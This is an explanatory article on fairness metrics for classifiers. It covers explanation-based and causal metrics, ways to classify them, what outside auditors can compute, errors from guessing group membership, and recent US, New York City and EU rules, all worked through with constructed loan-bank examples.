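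*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* proposes the narrower condition that, among people with the same task-relevant features, explanations should have the same distribution across groups. If income and savings are the relevant features, the bank with the points formula passes and the reversing lender fails. The drawback, as with conditional statistical parity, is that someone has to decide which features are relevant.

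Mougan and colleagues compared inspectors that used different inputs. In one simulation, a feature was related to group but irrelevant to the outcome, so the classifier learned to ignore it. An inspector that used the raw features raised a false alarm, while one that used attributions stayed near 0.5. On US income data, attributions predicted race better than the classifier's predictions did, as expected, because the predictions are sums of the attributions and contain less information. More usefully, the inspector could identify the features responsible, and education contributed much more than hours worked.

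A simpler approach looks only at the attribution for the protected attribute. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) treats a value near zero as a sign of statistical parity. Mougan and colleagues show that this works for linear models with independent features but fails when features are related. For the bank that scored people only by neighbourhood, the attribution for group would be zero even though the bank approved three times as many people from group A.

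*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) keeps one person's features fixed and explains their prediction several times, each time against a baseline from a different group. The metric is the variance of the rescaled attributions. Its definition also conditions on the true label, so explanation metrics don't all need the same inputs.

A developer who knows an auditor will inspect attributions can also build a model to produce misleading ones. The 2026 survey of explanation fairness cites work in which discriminatory models produced attributions that looked fair, and concludes that explanations calculated after training cannot certify that a decision process is fair. Attributions can still provide evidence of a problem that nobody has tried to hide.

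Other metrics need inputs that are further from the original six groups. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a survey-based measure by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, which is the share of people who consider every feature in a classifier fair to use. If 80 of 100 people accept income and 70 accept neighbourhood, between 50 and 70 accept both, so the analyst needs each person's answers to both questions. For variants of the measure, people also say whether they would still accept a feature if it improved accuracy or increased a disparity. The basic measure uses neither decisions nor labels, but the analyst needs such data for the variants to check whether each feature actually raises accuracy or disparity.

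Hort and colleagues also leave metrics for *representations* outside their six categories. A representation is a transformed version of the features, often designed to hide group membership. Nine papers in their survey tested whether a model could still recover the protected attribute from the representation, which applies the inspector's method at an earlier stage.

### Other ways to sort the metrics

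Researchers also group metrics by whom they are meant to protect, the statistical relationship they require, the kind of causal question they involve, and how they treat bias in the labels.

| Information used | Group or individual | Statistical criterion | Causal level | Treatment of label bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in the dataset | Mostly group | None of the three | Observational | Not applicable |
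| Decisions or scores alone | Group | Independence | Observational | Transforming |
| Decisions with labels | Mostly group | Separation or sufficiency, with exceptions | Observational | Preserving |
| Scores with labels | Group | Separation or sufficiency | Observational | Preserving |
| Similarity | Individual | None of the three | Mostly observational | Transforming, but the swap test varies |
| Causal model | Both | None of the three | Interventional or counterfactual | Transforming |
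| Explanations | Mostly group | Often stricter than independence | Mostly observational | Transforming |

Metrics can also be grouped by whether they apply to groups or individuals. This distinction shows whose complaint a metric can support, and metrics with the same inputs can differ on it. For example, the reversing lender's average direct effect is zero, so a causal metric for groups finds no direct discrimination. Counterfactual fairness uses the same causal model but checks each applicant, and many of them would have received a different decision as a member of the other group.

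**Independence, separation and sufficiency.** Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan proposed these three criteria, which *The Fairness Field Guide* and Grazioso and colleagues use to organise group metrics:

- *Independence*: the decision is unrelated to group.
- *Separation*: the decision is unrelated to group among people with the same label.
- *Sufficiency*: the label is unrelated to group among people with the same decision.

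The definitions of independence, separation and sufficiency also apply to scores. The bank in the constructed example satisfies separation but not independence or sufficiency. Grouping metrics by information puts equalized odds and predictive parity together because both use decisions, labels and group. Under the three criteria, equalized odds belongs to separation and predictive parity to sufficiency, because they express different ideals. Separation reflects the applicant's point of view described earlier, and sufficiency reflects the loan officer's. Sufficiency also includes calibration, although calibration uses scores and predictive parity uses decisions.

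Some metrics fit none of the criteria. *The Fairness Field Guide* lists overall accuracy equality under independence, but a perfect classifier is equally accurate for both groups and still violates independence whenever base rates differ. Grazioso and colleagues instead give accuracy its own category. The guide also lists treatment equality under separation, but the bank satisfies separation exactly and fails treatment equality.

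*Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) classifies 34 notions of fairness partly by whether they are **observational, interventional or counterfactual**. These levels need different evidence. At the observational level, more records can give a better estimate of an approval rate. At the interventional level, an experiment that changes addresses could in principle test for proxy discrimination by neighbourhood. Counterfactual fairness requires knowing what would have happened to one applicant in another group, which neither more records nor an experiment can reveal. Grouping metrics by the information they use hides this difference between proxy discrimination and counterfactual fairness, because both use a causal graph.

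Islam and colleagues classify the swap test as observational. This is doubtful because the analyst has to change the classifier's inputs and run it again. That makes the test an experiment on the classifier, although it needs no causal model of people's lives.

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call a metric **bias-preserving** if every classifier that perfectly reproduces its labels satisfies it, and **bias-transforming** otherwise. A classifier that copied the prejudiced clerk's records would pass equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration, but fail statistical parity.

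Wachter and colleagues apply this test to the 20 definitions collected by Verma and Rubin and count 13 as bias-preserving, but their table marks only 11. Reaching 13 requires counting the swap test and fairness through unawareness, which a perfect classifier satisfies only if it can predict without the protected attribute. Treatment equality is also a doubtful member of the 11, because its ratio is 0/0 for a classifier that makes no mistakes. The appendix swaps the formulas for predictive parity and equal opportunity, but this doesn't affect their classification because a perfect classifier satisfies both.

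This distinction is almost the same as whether a metric compares predictions with labels, but it also raises the question of whether using those labels is justified. Wachter and colleagues describe equalized odds as conditional statistical parity with the historical label as the legitimate feature. They argue that conditioning on past outcomes has to be defended, just as conditioning on income does.

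Wachter and colleagues connect this to EU non-discrimination law, which they read as aiming to correct existing inequality as well as prevent new discrimination. Their opening example is the algorithm that set A-level grades in England in 2020, after the pandemic stopped exams. It used each school's past results, so strong students at historically weak schools received lower grades than they deserved. They argue that once a significant disparity is established, a developer's reliance on a bias-preserving metric could help a claimant make an initial case, which would leave the developer to justify the disparity.

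The name "bias-preserving" describes a perfect classifier better than a real one. The bank satisfies equalized odds, but the gap is 0.20 in its labels and 0.10 in its decisions. A bank that approved everyone would also satisfy equalized odds, and its decisions would have no gap.

A bias-transforming metric is not always the better choice. Wachter and colleagues warn that enforcing statistical parity in lending could lead lenders to make loans to people who can't repay them because discrimination has lowered their wages. More members of the disadvantaged group might then go bankrupt.

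## Which metrics can an auditor or regulator compute?

A bank can compute most fairness metrics for its own classifier, because it holds the applications, the scores and the repayment records. Journalists, regulators and applicants' lawyers usually have only some of these. The table shows which metrics an outsider can compute with each kind of access, assuming they also know everyone's group.

| What the outsider has | Metrics it allows | A real audit |
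|---|---|---|
| Published decisions | Statistical parity, disparate impact ratio | Amazon's same-day delivery areas, 2016 |
| Query access to the classifier | Swap test; Lipschitz condition, given a similarity measure | Staples' online prices, 2012 |
| Scores | Parity gap at any or all thresholds | Hiring tools in New York City, since 2023 |
| Decisions or scores, with later outcomes | Equalized odds, predictive parity, calibration, balance | COMPAS, 2016 |
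| Labels from the training data | Mean difference, label disparate impact | US health-cost algorithm, 2019 |
| Knowledge of causes, with some of the data above | Counterfactual fairness, path-specific effects | Berkeley admissions, 1973 |

Published decisions are the easiest to get. Amazon's customers could see which areas had free same-day delivery, so journalists needed only a map and census figures on race to compare access across racial groups.

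Query access means an outsider can submit cases and see the results. Staples set its online prices partly by how close a customer was to competitors' stores. Low-income customers often lived further from those stores and paid more, as De-Arteaga and colleagues describe. Anyone could look for this pattern by checking the price of the same item from different places. But to estimate approval rates among real applicants, an auditor must also know who applies.

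Later outcomes are harder to get. ProPublica could check COMPAS because both the scores and the arrests were in public records. A bank's repayment records are private, so an outsider would need the bank's cooperation or legal power to demand them.

The health-cost audit used patient records from a hospital, not the developer's training set. Those records listed patients' illnesses as well as their costs, which gave the researchers the second measure of need they required.

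According to Grazioso and colleagues, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2025 that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure actually applied. The explanation must be enough for the person to contest the decision, but it covers only their own case and doesn't include rates for groups.

### When nobody recorded the protected attribute

Nearly every metric in the table requires each person's group, which many organisations never record. In the real audits, this information often came from a source other than the developer. ProPublica used records of race from the sheriff's office, and the journalists who investigated Amazon used the census. In a swap test, the auditor invents the applicants and so chooses their groups.

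Other auditors guess people's groups from their names or addresses. Suppose an auditor has the decisions of the bank in the constructed example and guesses groups from names. The guesses are right for 80 percent of each group, and mistakes are equally common among approved and refused applicants. The 100 people the auditor counts as group A then include 80 members of A, 48 of them approved, and 20 members of B, 10 of them approved, so their approval rate is 58 percent. The rate for the people counted as group B is 52 percent by the same calculation. The auditor therefore measures a gap of 0.06, although the true gap is 0.10.

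When mistakes are unrelated to decisions in this way:

measured gap = true gap × (share of A among people counted as A − share of A among people counted as B)

Here the measured gap is 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.06. The distortion is worse when one group is small. With 900 applicants from A and 100 from B, and the same accuracy, the group counted as B would contain 180 members of A and only 80 members of B. The measured gap would be about 0.03.

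Such mistakes can change a legal result. If a bank approved 60 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B, the ratio would be 0.75, which fails the four-fifths test. With groups of equal size and the same guesses, the measured rates would be 57 and 48 percent, and the ratio of 0.84 would pass.

Guessing groups from addresses can have the opposite effect and overstate the gap between them. The neighbourhood bank described earlier approved everyone in the north, 60 people from A and 20 from B, and refused everyone in the south, 40 from A and 80 from B. An auditor who assigns northerners to A and southerners to B will measure approval rates of 100 percent for A and 0 percent for B, while the true rates are 60 and 20 percent.

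Auditors can try to reduce the error by dividing the measured gap by the difference in shares from the formula above. Or they can count each person partly in both groups, in proportion to the probability that the person belongs to each. A northerner would then count as 0.75 of a member of A and 0.25 of a member of B.

| Gap in approval rates | Constructed bank, groups guessed from names | Neighbourhood bank, groups guessed from addresses |
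|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Everyone assigned to the likelier group | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Same, divided by the difference in shares | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Everyone counted partly in both groups | 0.036 | 0.40 |

Each method gives the exact gap for one bank and a badly wrong one for the other. Dividing works when the clue to someone's group has no other connection with the decision. At the neighbourhood bank, the clue determines the decision. Dividing therefore gives an impossible gap of 2.40, while counting people partly in both groups gives the right answer. An auditor who has only guesses about people's groups cannot tell which situation applies.

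Asking a random sample of applicants for their group would help. But *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) notes that some people may decline, since members of protected groups may fear that others will use the information against them.

### The four-fifths rule since 2025

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), one of the four, enforces federal law against job discrimination. Under the guidelines, a ratio of selection rates below four-fifths is generally evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). A smaller difference in selection rates can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger difference may not count if the numbers are too small to be reliable.

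The test requires only decisions and group membership. The guidelines direct employers to keep records by sex, race and ethnic group. If an employer has not kept these records and a group is underrepresented in a job, agencies may infer adverse impact from that failure. Labels are needed at the next stage, when an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact is expected to validate it. One way is to show that the procedure predicts job performance.

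The federal government has since turned against this approach. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). It requires all agencies to give low priority to enforcing *disparate-impact liability*, under which a practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. It also requires a review of pending credit and housing cases that rely on this theory.

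In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they base liability on effects alone and push employers towards decisions based on race. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The Justice Department announced that employers would not violate Title VII simply because the aptitude tests, criminal-background checks or SAT scores they use produce different results for different groups.

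A claimant would need much more than two selection rates under this opinion. They would have to show that a particular practice caused the gap, which probably requires rates for each stage of hiring. They would also need evidence of an equally effective alternative with less impact. For a classifier, that could mean running another model on the same applicants and comparing both models' predictions with later job performance, which few people outside the company could do.

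The guidelines were still in effect when the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion, but agencies have begun to drop them. The OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to them from its regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent the White House its proposal to rescind them for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but the EEOC had not issued one as of that report. According to the EEOC's summary, rescinding the guidelines would not affect how other agencies apply them.

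Rescission would also leave the law behind the rule in place. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and neither an executive order nor a legal opinion can remove it. Employees can still sue, and a court can still compare selection rates.

The government may also stop collecting some of the data, because the EEOC (2026) has proposed ending a set of workforce reports that includes the EEO-1 form. Companies with at least 100 employees use this form to report how many workers they have by sex, race and job category, as Greene (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. The commission voted 2–1 for the proposal in July, arguing that the data are unnecessary for enforcement and may encourage discrimination. The form covers employees, not applicants, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from it. But it can show that a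 group is underrepresented in a job, which gives a regulator a reason to ask for hiring records.

### New York City's impact ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit each year for automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Employers must publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The main metric is an *impact ratio*. If the tool selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths rule. If the tool gives scores, the auditor does the same with *scoring rates*, where a group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample. The law sets no minimum ratio, and neither calculation uses outcomes.

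The two forms can give very different results for the same tool. Suppose an employer has the numbers from the loan example, with "approved" meaning "invited to an interview". The selection rates are 60 and 50 percent, so the impact ratio is 0.83. With the group-specific score, the median is 0.64. Sixty people in group A score above it and nobody in group B does, so the impact ratio is 0. With the pooled score, 110 of the 200 people share the top score of 0.727, so the median is also 0.727. Nobody scores above it, and the ratio is 0/0. The impact ratio can therefore be meaningless when a tool gives many people the same score.

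Compliance appears to be poor. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors who checked the same companies found at least 17 potential cases.

### The EU's duty to look for bias

The EU's AI Act treats certain uses of AI, including credit scoring and hiring, as high-risk. Developers of these systems must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Barr and colleagues point out that the Act defines neither bias nor fairness, but it requires technical documentation and instructions for use to describe how well a system performs for specific groups.

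The first duty suggests metrics that use labels and group membership, and the second suggests metrics that compare predictions with labels. But Grazioso and colleagues note that the Act leaves the choice of metric to developers, standards bodies and the interpretation of discrimination law.

EU discrimination law starts from a comparison of effects. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice would put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. Grazioso and colleagues emphasise the word "would", which allows an auditor to test a system before it has harmed anyone. A gap between groups does not prove discrimination, but it can shift the burden of proof to the organisation.

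A developer needs data on ethnicity to measure a gap between ethnic groups, and EU privacy law specially protects that data. The law gives the same protection to health data but not to data on sex or age, so a bank can compare men and women more easily than ethnic groups. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use specially protected data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete the data afterwards and may not give other parties access, so the exception helps developers more than independent auditors. Regulators are in a better position than auditors because the Act gives them access to the training, validation and test data.

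None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. According to Grazioso and colleagues, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and hiring.

### Testing a guide on the loan example

The law rarely names a metric, so several researchers have published guides to choosing one. The guide by Barr and colleagues is a flowchart based on twelve criteria, such as whether base rates are equal and which kind of mistake matters more.

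For the bank in the loan example, the guide recommends metrics that use scores, because lenders' thresholds change over time, for example with interest rates, and because the base rates differ (60 and 40 percent). The next choice is whether to prioritize *precision* (PPV) or *recall* (the true positive rate), and Barr and colleagues say that loan repayment calls for recall. The dataset is balanced, with half of the 200 labels positive, so the guide recommends comparing the AUC of each group.

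Both of the bank's scores pass because each has the same AUC in every group. By following the guide, the bank has therefore chosen a metric that cannot show that the group-specific score would exclude group B at a threshold of 0.7.

A different answer about precision and recall would change the result:

| What the bank emphasises | Recommended metric | Pooled score | Group-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
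| Recall | AUC in each group | Passes | Passes |
| Precision | Calibration within groups | Fails | Passes |
| Both equally | Balance for both classes | Passes | Fails |

Barr and colleagues choose recall because wrong predictions about loans can be costly. But a lender usually loses the most by approving someone who defaults, which is a reason to choose precision if repayment is the positive label. A bank could defend any row of the table, so the guide does not determine which metric to use.

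The bank satisfies equalized odds without equal base rates, so the guide is also too strict when it says that metrics from the confusion matrix require them. Barr and colleagues support the guide's claim with an example of thieves, in which 90 percent of professionals and 10 percent of amateurs reoffend. One group has 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and the other has the reverse. If a court labels every professional high-risk and every amateur low-risk, the false positive rate is 53 percent in the first group and 1 percent in the second.

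The court could equalise the error rates and still keep some accuracy, contrary to their claim that no method could. It could label as high-risk 66 percent of the professionals in the first group, chosen at random, and all the professionals and 34 percent of the amateurs in the second. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of about 65 percent and a false positive rate of about 35 percent. Accuracy would fall sharply, from 90 to 65 percent, but the labels would still be much better than chance.

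### Which metrics survive biased data?

Barr and colleagues advise against individual metrics when someone suspects the data are biased, because these metrics compare predictions with people's features and ignore the labels. Two people with the same features might have different labels because of prejudice, and an individual metric would not reveal this difference. Barr and colleagues prefer group metrics, most of which compare predictions with labels.

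This advice works only if the labels are more trustworthy than the features. Three hypothetical banks each have 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. At each bank, 60 people in each group would really repay, but the bank approves 60 from group A and only 40 from group B.

- At the first bank, the prejudiced clerk recorded 20 of group B's repayers as defaulters. The classifier learned to refuse them because of their neighbourhood, although their incomes and savings match those of people it approves.
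- At the second, the labels are correct, but a biased credit rating understates the reliability of 20 repayers in group B. The bank approves everyone with a good rating and nobody else.
- At the third, the credit rating is based on the clerk's records, so both the labels and the features are wrong.

For the Lipschitz condition, suppose that two people count as alike at the first bank if they have the same income and savings, and at the other two banks if they have the same credit rating.

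| What is biased | Equalized odds, using the bank's labels | Lipschitz condition | Statistical parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Passes | Fails | 0.20 |
| Features | Fails | Passes | 0.20 |
| Both | Passes | Passes | 0.20 |

The guide's advice is right for the second bank but wrong for the first, where the individual metric detects the problem and equalized odds does not. The objection to individual metrics therefore applies at least as strongly to metrics that depend on the labels being correct.

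Statistical parity shows a gap at all three banks, but the guide recommends it mainly when equal selection rates are required. A user who distrusts the labels may therefore end up with a metric that relies on them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two ways labels can be biased. A label may record a different outcome from the one that matters, as cost differed from illness, or it may record a human judgement. In either case, an auditor can look for a second measure of the outcome. At the first bank, the original payment receipts would show that the 20 people had repaid.
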